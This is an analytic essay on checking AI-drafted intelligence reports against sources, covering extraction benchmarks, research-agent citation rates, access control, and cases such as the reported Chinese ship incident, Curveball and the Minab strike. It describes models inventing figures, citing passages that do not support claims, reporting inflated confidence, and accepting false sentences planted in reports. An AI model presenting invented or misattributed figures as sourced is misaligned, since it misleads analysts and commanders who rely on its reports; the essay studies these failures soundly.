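The closest public tests to this work come from cyber threat intelligence, where companies and researchers publish long reports on hacking groups. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave 350 such reports to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 and asked them to extract the group responsible, the campaign (the group's name plus a start date), the software vulnerabilities exploited and the method of attack. The researchers compared the answers with a hand-curated dataset.

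Mezzi and colleagues used 350 full, real reports averaging 3,009 words because earlier studies had used very short texts. Those studies reported precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) of 83 to 89 percent on inputs averaging 18 to 106 words. On the full reports, without worked examples in the prompt, the models' precision was 87 to 89 percent for the group's name, 72 to 77 percent for the campaign, 67 to 72 percent for vulnerabilities and 53 to 68 percent for attack methods. Their recall (the share of correct items that they found) was 87 to 90 percent for vulnerabilities. Mezzi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to other material in real reports, such as other groups that used the same method or other methods the same group once used.

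Adding examples to the prompt improved the models' results on vulnerabilities but made them worse at naming the group. After further training on 70 percent of the reports, all three models got worse at naming groups and campaigns, while Gemini's precision on attack methods rose from 68 to 89 percent. When the researchers ran the same prompts ten times, average scores shifted by at most two percentage points. They count this as inconsistency, but it's small compared with the error rate.

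In the study's second task, the models received only a group's name and description and had to supply the rest from their training data. They recalled between 6 and 17 percent of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited. The two tasks have different answer keys, so this isn't exactly comparable to the 87 to 90 percent in the first task, but the gap is large enough to show why it matters whether a number came from a document or from the model's memory.

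These models are now old. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) repeated the extraction task in October 2026 on the same collection, using two cheap recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) and a flagship model (GPT-6.1-Sol). The test covered 315 reports on 354 campaigns. Precision ranged from 3 to 34 percent, and the flagship did no better overall than the cheap models.

Qian warns against comparing the precision figures directly with those of Mezzi and colleagues. Qian counted everything a model listed, but the answer key contained only the main items for each campaign. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report in the test set, and the key never had more than two. The difference in precision therefore does not mean that models got worse between the two studies.

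The more useful result is the breakdown of the errors. Qian took a sample of 360 extracted items and estimated from it what all the wrong answers consisted of:

- 65.6 percent were background mentions, which means that the item was in the report but belonged to some other event;
- 19.9 percent were relevant to the event but missing from the answer key;
- 1.2 percent had no support in the text.

Two language models from other companies did the labelling, a third settled disagreements, and no human expert had checked a sample. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors would not easily explain the difference between 65.6 and 1.2 percent. In a separate count that didn't depend on the labelling, more than 99 percent of the wrongly listed vulnerabilities did appear somewhere in the report.

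Searching a source for a number is a weak test of whether the source supports the claim. Suppose a report on the 7th Brigade mentions that the neighbouring 9th has 24 launchers. If an AI draft assigns those launchers to the 7th, a search for "24" will still succeed, even though the report doesn't support the claim. The checker has to read the sentence around the number to see which unit it describes.

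Asking the model to point to its evidence helps only a little. Qian tested whether the passage a model relied on contained the extracted item, and under the strictest matching rule the flagship model passed about 40 percent of the time. Many of the failures were differences in wording, such as a model writing the standard term "Spearphishing Link" where the report had "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". That substitution is harmless, but the same kind of substitution does harm when it changes "most" to "18 to 20".

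Qian also inserted one false sentence into reports on 45 targets. When the sentence attributed the attack to a made-up vulnerability, the two cheap models accepted it in 95.6 and 100 percent of cases. In a sense their output was faithful to the text, which contained the false statement, so only a truth check would catch the error. A different insertion was explicitly marked as unrelated to the case, but DeepSeek still failed on fidelity by tying the fake vulnerability to the attack in 26.7 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent for GLM. Qian didn't run the insertion tests on the flagship model, which might do better.

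Confidence scores didn't solve the problem in either study. GPT-4o's confidence in its extractions differed from its accuracy by an average of 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the type of item. Qian's models typically reported confidence above 80 percent on items that were correct 5 to 32 percent of the time. Counting how often an item recurred across five extraction runs was a better guide to what a reviewer should read first. But this count measured agreement with the text, not truth, and in one such ranking of hacking group names, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong.

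### Citations and guessing in research agents

Research agents, which are AI systems that search for documents and write cited reports, resemble a drafting tool more closely than an extraction test does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives results from two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On a 2025 benchmark by Du and colleagues, between 78 percent (OpenAI's Deep Research) and 94 percent (Claude with search) of citations supported their claims. In an estimate with 60 citations, about 13 would fail to support their claims at the lower rate and about four at the higher. On the 2026 benchmark DRACO, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy. DRACO grades reports against rubrics, so a score of 65 percent doesn't necessarily mean that a third of the citations were wrong.

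A 2023 audit cited in *Beyond fabrication* found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences from commercial AI search engines. Stronger models have come out since then, and they probably make fewer errors on the same tasks.

Software can do part of the tracing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, reports that models trained to judge whether a source supports a claim levelled off on a 2024 benchmark at an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of near 80 percent. The survey still described automated checking of support as an open problem in August 2026. In *DeepFact* (2026), AI agents audited each other's fact-checks, and the audited verdicts were more accurate than the original ones. Weaker and stronger auditors did about equally well, because the available evidence limited them more than their skill at judging it. An AI auditor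 on the checker's network would have the same trouble with B as the checker.

Some false figures arise because a model answers a question when it should decline to. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how often this happens on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. In the firm's fall 2026 tests, this rate differed widely among leading models.

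A model's overall error rate can be much lower than these rates. A model that knows 90 percent of the answers and guesses on half of the rest is wrong 5 percent of the time. The rates matter most when retrieval finds nothing, for example when no record exists of how many of the brigade's launchers work. A model with a high rate is then more likely to fill the gap with a plausible number. Nobody has shown that the rates are the same when a model drafts from documents, but they differ enough between models to be worth asking about when an office chooses a drafting tool.

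### From open documents to classified ones

All these measurements come from open documents. The same types of error should occur with classified documents, because they arise from how models handle long texts containing several similar items, and a classified report on one brigade will often mention neighbouring brigades. Qian expects background confusion to occur in other fields but tested only threat reports.

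The percentages could be better or worse for military reports. A single agent report may be much shorter than 3,009 words, and models did well on short texts even in the older studies. But Mezzi and colleagues chose publicly documented hacking groups, which should already have been in the models' training data. That data contains less about a secret unit, and what it does contain may be a handbook figure. Names are another difficulty. Qian found seven reports that identified the attackers only by an operation's codename, not by the group's usual name. Military reporting also uses codenames and cover designations, so a model could easily attribute a count to the wrong unit or fail to find it.

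An intelligence office would also have trouble measuring this rate for its own drafts. Researchers can usually open the pages that a public research agent cites, but the office would have to leave out every citation its checkers couldn't open, including those to compartmented sources like B. A 94 percent pass rate on the remaining citations would be reassuring about record A and image C but wouldn't show whether the draft had quoted B correctly.

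Published work doesn't fill these gaps. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed an evaluation in which models could draft structured threat reports, but none met analysts' standards on complex questions about who was behind an attack. None of the papers they reviewed tested whether AI-assisted intelligence improved people's decisions.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report written with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode. Other outlets have retold CNN's account, but retelling it doesn't confirm it.

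According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice that this was wrong, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

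Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a long CNN passage about a report that the military began to act on. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

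CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying (Schuler, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026). It also didn't specify where the ship was bound (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A system that could search classified databases presumably ran on a government network, but the model inside it could still have been a commercial product. The Pentagon and the Pacific command didn't respond to CNN, and three senators have since asked for an investigation (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026).

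No public account explains how the chatbot went wrong. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion. That may be right, but Qian's results suggest that the model could instead have found a real mention of nuclear components in an intercept about another ship and attached it to this one. The public accounts also leave out whether the report had citations.

Retellings also need to be traced to the original report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In CNN's passage, the analyst wrote the report and officials discovered that AI had generated it. The two versions share nearly all the same words, so a keyword search would find a match even though the retelling credits the discovery to the analyst who made the mistake.

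Checking one claim against its source would very probably have caught the error. Someone needed to ask which line of the manifest information, or which intercept, identified the cargo as nuclear components. If none did, the claim was unsupported, or at best an inference that the report should have labelled as one. The check would have removed the stated reason for boarding, though it wouldn't have established what was on board.

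The standard format may have made people less likely to question the analysis. Schuler writes that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials learned of the AI's role only when they looked closely, which suggests the report had no prominent AI label. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI produces, and its sources described similar earlier errors.

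Lack of access to the sources doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The analyst had entered the manifest information into the chatbot, so they could have reread it. The tool could search the databases that held the intercepts, although it isn't public whether the analyst could open the intercepts directly. Officials found the mistake in the short time before the boarding, so at least some people in the chain could see enough of the evidence to catch it. Commanders who had only the formatted report may have been less able to check it, but no account mentions anyone asking for the underlying intelligence and being refused.

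## When the checker is not allowed to see the source

In the brigade estimate, by contrast, lack of access does prevent the check, because the checker can't open B, the agent report cited for the 18 to 20 working launchers. How much that matters depends on whether the model had access to less material than the checker, the same material or more when it wrote the figure. Different errors can go unnoticed in each case.

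### What the model could read and what the checker can read

A model often has less access than the person checking it. For example, GenAI.mil opened on the unclassified network, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the version of ChatGPT the department added on 31 August 2026 was also for unclassified work. A checker with a Secret clearance can open nearly everything such a model has read, so the fidelity check is straightforward, but it does not reveal omissions. If the model had only an unclassified handbook and a press report, it could write "24 launchers" with two accurate citations and never mention the image that shows 16. If it wrote "there is no sign of recent losses", that would mean only that the unclassified files contain no such sign.

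To find these gaps, the checker has to search the classified holdings for the same unit. The checker can't then correct the draft to "16" on the unclassified network, because the number comes from classified imagery. The office has to move the draft to the classified network and finish it there.

The fidelity check is easiest when the model and the checker can read the same material, but then they also lack the same information. If neither could see anything newer than record A, both would arrive at 24, and the checker's agreement would add little as a second opinion. Even with the same permissions, the two may not read the same passages, because a search gives the model only a few from the material it is allowed to use.

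When the model has read a report that the checker isn't allowed to see, a wrong unit, a missing "about" and a made-up number all look to the checker like facts from that report. People also tend to give a secret source the benefit of the doubt, so a checker who notices that image C shows only 16 launchers may assume that something in B explains the difference. If the model took "18 to 20" from B rather than making it up, the draft has also breached security by disclosing part of a compartmented report to someone outside the compartment.

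One draft can contain all three situations, so the checker has to compare access for each source separately. It helps to know which network the model ran on, whose account requested the draft, and which passages the retrieval log lists.

### How software controls what a model reads

Retrieval software can enforce access rules because the documents stay separate from the model. When an office loads a report, the software splits it into passages and labels each with the report's classification, compartment and permitted readers. When an analyst asks for a draft, the software looks up the analyst's permissions and searches only the passages the analyst may read. The idea is older than language models. The presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) recommended in *Information sharing*, a chapter of its 2005 report, that agencies catalogue all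 data so that the network could compare a user's privileges with the data's sensitivity.

The software applies the drafter's permissions, not the checker's. An analyst admitted to B's compartment could request the brigade draft, get a passage of B into the model's input, and save the result in a folder that the checker can open. Markings should prevent this. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (ICD 710, 2013) requires control markings to carry forward to any new format that incorporates the information, unless the originator consents to drop them, and that would cover a machine draft. But if somebody summarises B in an email without a compartment label, the software will treat the summary as open. Another common mistake is to let the software search with its own account, which can read everything, instead of the analyst's.

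This kind of filtering doesn't work for what a model has learned in training. Training adjusts billions of weights slightly for each piece of text, so the information from one report is spread across weights that also encode everything else, and there is no passage to label or discard. A filter on the model's output can block a known codename or a copied sentence, but it will probably miss a paraphrase, and it can't detect whether "18 to 20" came from a secret report or from arithmetic.

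An agency that trains on restricted reports therefore has to restrict the model itself. It can limit access to people who may read everything in the training data, or it can train a separate model, or a separate set of add-on weights, for each compartment. It is simpler to keep restricted reports out of training and supply them only by retrieval, which can also leave a log for the checker. If an originator withdraws a report, the office can delete it from a document store in minutes, while removing it from a trained model is difficult and hard to verify.

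A draft that combines several items can need a higher classification than any of them. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. For example, if ten unclassified memos each give the date of the latest image of one enemy garrison, a table of all ten dates could show how often the satellite passes and which garrisons it never photographs. A compilation of Secret items can likewise be more sensitive than any single item in it.

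A table compiled from many records can need a higher classification marking than any of the records alone. Language models make this more likely because they can put 40 records into one table in seconds. Software that gives the table the highest marking among its sources would then mark it too low. A checker may also be allowed to read every source but not the finished draft. An office might respond by splitting the draft among several checkers, who would check each figure, but nobody would examine the judgment that combines them.

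These problems are becoming more pressing as commercial models move onto classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 to put AI from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection on such networks, and added Oracle hours later. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon left out Anthropic because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists Anthropic among four companies that received contracts worth up to $200 million each in summer 2025. NATO acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes language models, for its operational command in 2025.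 A model allowed to run on a classified network may not be allowed to search every document there, so the checker has to ask which documents each tool can search.

### Five ways to check a closed report

The checker has five options for B. The table lists them roughly in order of cost, with the deadlines that ODNI has published.

| Option | Published deadline | What it can establish about fidelity | What it can establish about truth |
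|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source descriptor | None | Almost nothing | The source's access and record, as the owner describes them |
| Ask for a tearline | 7 calendar days, or 24 hours if urgent | Confirms a figure that the tearline contains | Little |
| Query the originator | 3 days, with an extension generally of no more than 7, or 24 hours if time-critical | A yes or no on the exact wording | How the source knew, and whether anyone has tested the source |
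| Have a cleared colleague compare | None | A full comparison | Whether the report is detailed and consistent |
| Seek access | 10 business days for a first answer | A full comparison by the checker | Whether the report is detailed and consistent |

These times are targets, and actual waits may be longer. A shorter wait also doesn't mean the check is easier to arrange. A colleague down the corridor may finish in an hour, but asking them calls in a favour and requires a suitable room and computer.

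The checker can read the source's **descriptor** in a minute if the draft has one. ICD 206 requires one where a source's quality matters to a judgment. If B's descriptor mentions "indirect access", the agent probably heard about the launchers from somebody else. That affects whether the claim is likely to be true, but it doesn't help the checker tell whether B contains a number. The checker can also ask the drafter whether a less restricted report has the same information. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ICD 208) requires agencies to use the least classified reporting when similar information of similar credibility exists at several levels.

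**A tearline** gives the substance of a report without the details that would expose its source. One may already exist for B. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209) requires a tearline for reports that contain threat information and carry an originator-control marking, though much of the directive concerns threats inside the United States. If B has no tearline, the checker can request one, stating who will read it and why. The 24-hour deadline applies only to an imminent threat to the United States or its people, and a flight past the brigade tomorrow may or may not count as one.

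Requesters may propose the wording, so the checker could submit the draft's own phrase, "18 to 20 are operational". If the originator approves it as a statement of what B contains, the claim passes the fidelity check. A refusal could mean either that B doesn't contain the number or that releasing it would endanger the agent. The originator has to justify a denial, which may show which reason applies, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency.

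A vague tearline is also ambiguous, because the original may be more precise. ODNI requires the facts, judgments, confidence levels and probability terms in a sanitised version to be congruent with the original, but if B had the figure 19, its owner could still truthfully release "most". The owner may also leave compartmented information out of a tearline altogether, and that could include all of B.

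**The originator** can answer questions that no released text would settle. For B, the checker should ask whether the report gives a number of working launchers, whether the agent counted them or heard about them, and whether anyone has tested the agent's access. The deadlines in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* cover requests to pass on originator-controlled information, not questions about it. An originator may also have good reason to stop answering, because if the checker asks whether the number is above 15, then 17, then 19, the replies soon reveal it.

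Under the same guidance, a product that incorporates originator-controlled information may also go only to that information's authorised recipients, unless the originator approves others. Recipients may not take operational action based on the information without advance permission. If B carries the marking, the checker should therefore make one request that covers the fidelity question, release to the commander and use in planning the flight.

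Originator control is looser inside an agency than between agencies. ODNI treats each intelligence agency as a single organisation, so a recipient can share a marked report with colleagues there who have the clearance and the need to know. The main barrier for a checker in the same agency is then the compartment. If the checker thinks a marking is wrong, ODNI expects them to challenge it, but a successful challenge removes a restriction and doesn't verify any number.

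**A cleared colleague** can do the whole fidelity check. The checker writes down which points to compare, and the colleague takes the draft and the retrieval log to a system approved for the compartment.

In the brigade example, the colleague finds that the agent reported only that "most" of the launchers worked. Neither B nor any other passage in the model's input gives a number of working launchers, so the model invented "18 to 20". At first the colleague is allowed to tell the checker only that the claim fails, because even the word "most" comes from a compartmented report. The checker then asks B's owner to release that word in a tearline, and the owner agrees.

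The claim moves from "impossible to open" to "unsupported", though the colleague still doesn't know whether the agent was right. The draft loses its most useful number and can now report only that, according to a human source 14 months ago, most of the brigade's launchers worked. "Most" would mean at least 13 of the 24 launchers in record A, or at least nine of the 16 in image C. The commander had been planning against 18 to 20.

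**Seeking access** to B is the most expensive option. ICD 501 distinguishes discovering that a report exists from retrieving its contents, and ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) sets out what happens when the two sides disagree:

1. The checker sends a written request to the steward, the office responsible for the report, and explains the mission need.
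2. The steward has 10 business days to explain a full or partial refusal.
3. The checker's agency has a sensitive review board of senior officers, which has five business days to consult the checker and decide whether to dispute the refusal.
4. That board and the steward's board have seven business days to settle the dispute.
5. If they fail, they have three business days to send it to the Director of National Intelligence, whose staff have 15 more to prepare it.

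If every step takes its full time, the case reaches the director after 40 business days, and the director has no deadline. B would be about 16 months old by then. Requesters can ask for faster handling when lives are at stake or a decision is time-critical.

The rules favour the checker more than this timetable suggests. The steward has to accept the checker's stated role and mission as proof of need to know unless it has specific information to the contrary. To refuse because of the risk, it needs "specific, articulable facts" showing that the risk significantly outweighs the need. The boards can also agree on partial or sanitised content, and their members, who normally have access to everything, can request hidden material on a colleague's behalf. These rules apply to intelligence agencies, so a checker on a field staff may need one of them to make the request. Access to a partner country's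 report, such as D, also depends on the partner's consent.

### The Curveball case

The best-known failure to check a closed source contributed to the case for invading Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, told Germany's intelligence service that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the Germans controlled access to him and passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency. His claims led to about 100 reports. Two other sources on the mobile factories supplied one report each, and a fourth source was a known fabricator.

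American analysts couldn't question Curveball, establish his motives or verify that he had been where he claimed. The Germans told American officials that he would refuse to speak to Americans and that he spoke no English. An American who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke English very well and had a bad hangover. DIA's human intelligence service did not try to validate him, because it saw itself as a conduit and thought validation was the analysts' job. In its *List of Findings and Recommendations*, the WMD Commission called this "a major failure in operational tradecraft".

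The analysts judged the reports by what they could see, which was technical detail and a plausible story. Satellite images contradicted part of the story by showing a wall across the route that the mobile trailers supposedly took. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. A drafter could similarly dismiss image C by assuming that the brigade had hidden its other eight launchers. That assumption may be true, but the drafter would need separate evidence for it.

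In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. That autumn a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up, and warned that the service would deny this if asked officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the case rested on other sources too. At a heated meeting in December, one of his subordinates argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that his information shouldn't be used. A CIA weapons analyst argued that the information was detailed, accurate and corroborated, and her view prevailed.

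The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint product, expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. It attributed the claims about mobile factories to multiple sources and described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered credible, which apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003 without hearing about the doubts. The division chief later said he had warned both the CIA's director and the deputy director, but neither remembered such a warning.

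On 24 January 2003, 12 days before the speech, the CIA finally asked for transcripts of Curveball's answers about biological weapons, so that it could compare the claims with his own words. Three days later, its officers in Germany were still trying to get them. Five German officials later said that Curveball had never claimed to produce germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. That is hard to reconcile with American accounts, in which he claimed to have been present when an accident during production killed 12 people. The transcripts might show whether the reports misstated his words.

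Even a perfect fidelity check wouldn't have corrected the estimate, though, because Curveball was lying. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall, and the agencies recalled all his reports.

In September 2004 the CIA began adding more context to its source descriptions, to tell readers more about sources they could not see. Another reform required agencies that supply sources for a national estimate to review and confirm those sources' reliability, and the agencies' officers joined the drafting from the start. The WMD Commission also recommended common procedures, led by the CIA, for validating human sources.

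DIA issued a warning about the known fabricator in May 2002 but didn't recall his report or attach the warning to it, so the report appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. In another reform, DIA began reissuing such reports with the warning attached. The attached warning also matters for retrieval, because software that finds an old report without it will pass the report to the model like any other. ODNI now requires agencies to tell the recipients of a tearline when their view of its source changes, but someone still has to record the change in the database the model searches.

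### Protecting sources and widening access

The case for compartments is strongest for agents like the one behind B. In *Information sharing*, the WMD Commission warned that even an accidental disclosure can get agents killed, or ruin technical systems that cost billions of dollars and took over a decade to acquire. Secrecy also had a purpose in the Curveball case, even though his story was false. CIA officers wrote in early 2003 that the family he had left in Iraq would be killed if his identity came out, and that danger could have been real.

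The commission nevertheless thought the agencies protected too much information. Managers faced consequences for security failures but not for failing to share, so offices that collected intelligence had little reason to open their files. The commission wanted someone other than the collectors to decide who got access. It also thought strict need-to-know rules couldn't work on a network, because the owner of a report can't predict who will need it. It suggested, among other things, that a search should show that a restricted report exists and name someone who can quickly decide on access. ICD 501 follows the same idea by separating discovery from retrieval.

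The Curveball case is weaker evidence for wide access than it first appears. CIA weapons analysts had seen messages about his behaviour and still believed him. Analysts at other agencies hadn't seen those messages and might have been harder to convince, but nobody can know. Readers of the estimate clearly lacked a short statement, which need not have identified Curveball, that the claim depended almost entirely on one man whom American intelligence had been unable to vet.

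AI drafting strengthens both the case for restricting access to sources and the case for checking drafts against them. A model that can search many compartments is a tempting target, because a spy with one stolen account could collect in an hour what once took years to photocopy. But models can also cite closed reports far faster than originators can answer questions about them. An agency that lets a model read a compartment should therefore appoint someone with access to that compartment to compare drafts with the reports. That person would tell the outside checker which claims the reports support, without revealing the agents' identities.

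## When the source is out of date

A source may be out of date even when the checker has access to it. The draft on the 7th Air Defence Brigade correctly copies the figure of 24 launchers from record A, but an analyst last reviewed that record six years ago. The checker has to find out how old the count is before judging how far to trust it, and the date on the record may not show this.

### Five dates behind one figure

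A figure in a machine draft can have five dates behind it:

- when a person or sensor observed the fact (the date of information);
- when somebody reported it;
- when somebody entered it in a database;
- when an analyst last reviewed the entry;
- when the model's training data ends.

The date on a database record can be years later than the observation it describes. Suppose a satellite photographed the 9th Brigade's garrison in March 2017. An image analyst reported the count in May, someone entered it in the database in 2018, and another analyst reviewed the entry in 2020. A search in 2026 returns a record marked 2020, but the count is from 2017.

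The brigade draft includes none of these dates. It is dated today and uses the present tense (the brigade "has 24 launchers"), which the model added because a database field has no tense. Retrieval software may also give the model only the text of a passage, without the date stored in a separate field. Many search tools rank passages by how well they match the request, not by age, so an old record can rank above a new image. Endnotes only partly solve this, because they give the date a source was issued, which for a database export may be today even if its records are old.

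The checker has to find each observation date in a different place. Image C is easy to date because an image file normally includes the time of capture, so five months is the age of the observation itself. Agent reports usually give the date of information separately from the date of the report, and the checker can ask the colleague with access to the compartment for both dates on B. If the agent saw the launchers two months before reporting them, B's information is 16 months old, not 14. The same question applies to D, the partner's report.

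The database's change log should show when somebody entered the count in record A. The record gives the review date, but the checker also needs to know what the reviewer did, because the review field shows the same date whether the reviewer recounted the launchers on a new image or only corrected the spelling of the garrison's name. Only a recount would make the count current as of that day. Record A has no date of information, so the checker can conclude only that the count is at least six years old.

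Developers usually publish the date on which a model's training data ends, and the drafting office should know which version it runs. A model whose data ends in January 2026 can't have learned of anything later from its training, but a figure it gives could come from a handbook printed in 2012. The checker can't date such a figure until somebody finds the handbook.

### MIDB and its planned successor

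In the United States, a record like A would normally be in DIA's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It holds orders of battle, data on infrastructure such as runways and ports, and general information on foreign forces, and analysts update it by hand, according to OODA Loop's *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base*. SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space* dates the design to the 1990s, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* dates the database to the 1980s.

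Kathy Bukolt, who leads the office building MIDB's successor, told SIGNAL Media about an error that had spread through MIDB. Analysts noticed that the information on two facilities was inconsistent and traced the problem to a faulty data source that had affected hundreds of records. Bukolt couldn't say how the faulty data had got in or how long it had been there. Each affected record may have had its own entry and review dates, but a reader could not have detected the error from them.

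The successor is the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), a cloud-based system that uses machine learning to sort incoming data. DIA began work on it in 2018. The first module, on infrastructure, came out in 2020, and that year the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence made MARS a major acquisition programme, according to C4ISRNET. Bukolt said that analysts using MARS had corrected the hundreds of faulty records 21 hours faster than they could have in MIDB.

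The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the project in *Defense Intelligence* (November 2020). It found that MIDB could not meet current needs and that MARS faced policy, technical and operational risks. For example, MARS had to take in signals, text and imagery, and no single data model could handle all of them. GAO's main criticism was that DIA had no comprehensive plan for consulting the commands and agencies that would use the system. Some of them didn't know whether their feedback affected which features DIA built first. GAO recommended such a plan, DIA issued one in June 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. Because the recommendation was about consultation, carrying it out did not update any records in MIDB.

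In October 2024 DIA expected MARS to be fully operational in 2026, about a year later than first planned, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later reported that the programme was on track for early 2026, after which DIA would retire MIDB. But in July 2026 The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, said MIDB was still in use and the transition was years behind schedule. DIA didn't directly address the delay when Bloomberg asked about it.

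A checker in late 2026 therefore can't assume that MARS has replaced MIDB, and should ask which of the two a figure came from. MARS also takes in existing data, so a figure recently added to it may come from a count made six years ago.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Out-of-date data appears to have been a main cause of the deadliest reported strike in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. On Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran and the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) draws on video, satellite images and interviews. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Some children were still waiting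 when missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound and the school collapsed.

The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to it, and satellite images show its conversion. A fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report that the Oman Observer republished. The watchtowers near the building came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and the first visible play area to 2017 or earlier. So by the time of the strike, the building had looked like a school from above for about nine years.

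According to the Times report, officers at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, created the coordinates for the strike from outdated US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, which still coded the school building as a military target.

According to The Decoder's account of the Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but word didn't spread far enough among the staffs and agencies to reach the people who developed targets.

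According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, the image dates from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were all there. Someone who examined it without relying on the existing label might have recognised a school. In that case, the age of the image was less of a problem than the label, which was even older and which later reviews did not change.

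The Pentagon's platform for developing targets also had built-in alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, according to a CNN report of 7 July recounted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts couldn't update everything before the strikes began. Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two anonymous sources who said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon has not published its own account. In a letter of 13 July, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators raised the 2019 note, the fruitless reviews and the warnings, but they took all three from the press, so the letter doesn't confirm them.

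Several offices could have caught the error. Central Command is responsible for checking what it receives from DIA, and when DIA's data is old, intelligence officers should update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional step, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it isn't clear whether anyone asked for it. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. The Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites might have been a second safeguard. But a former official in the office that helped update the lists told the Associated Press that they were known to be out of date, and that updating stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

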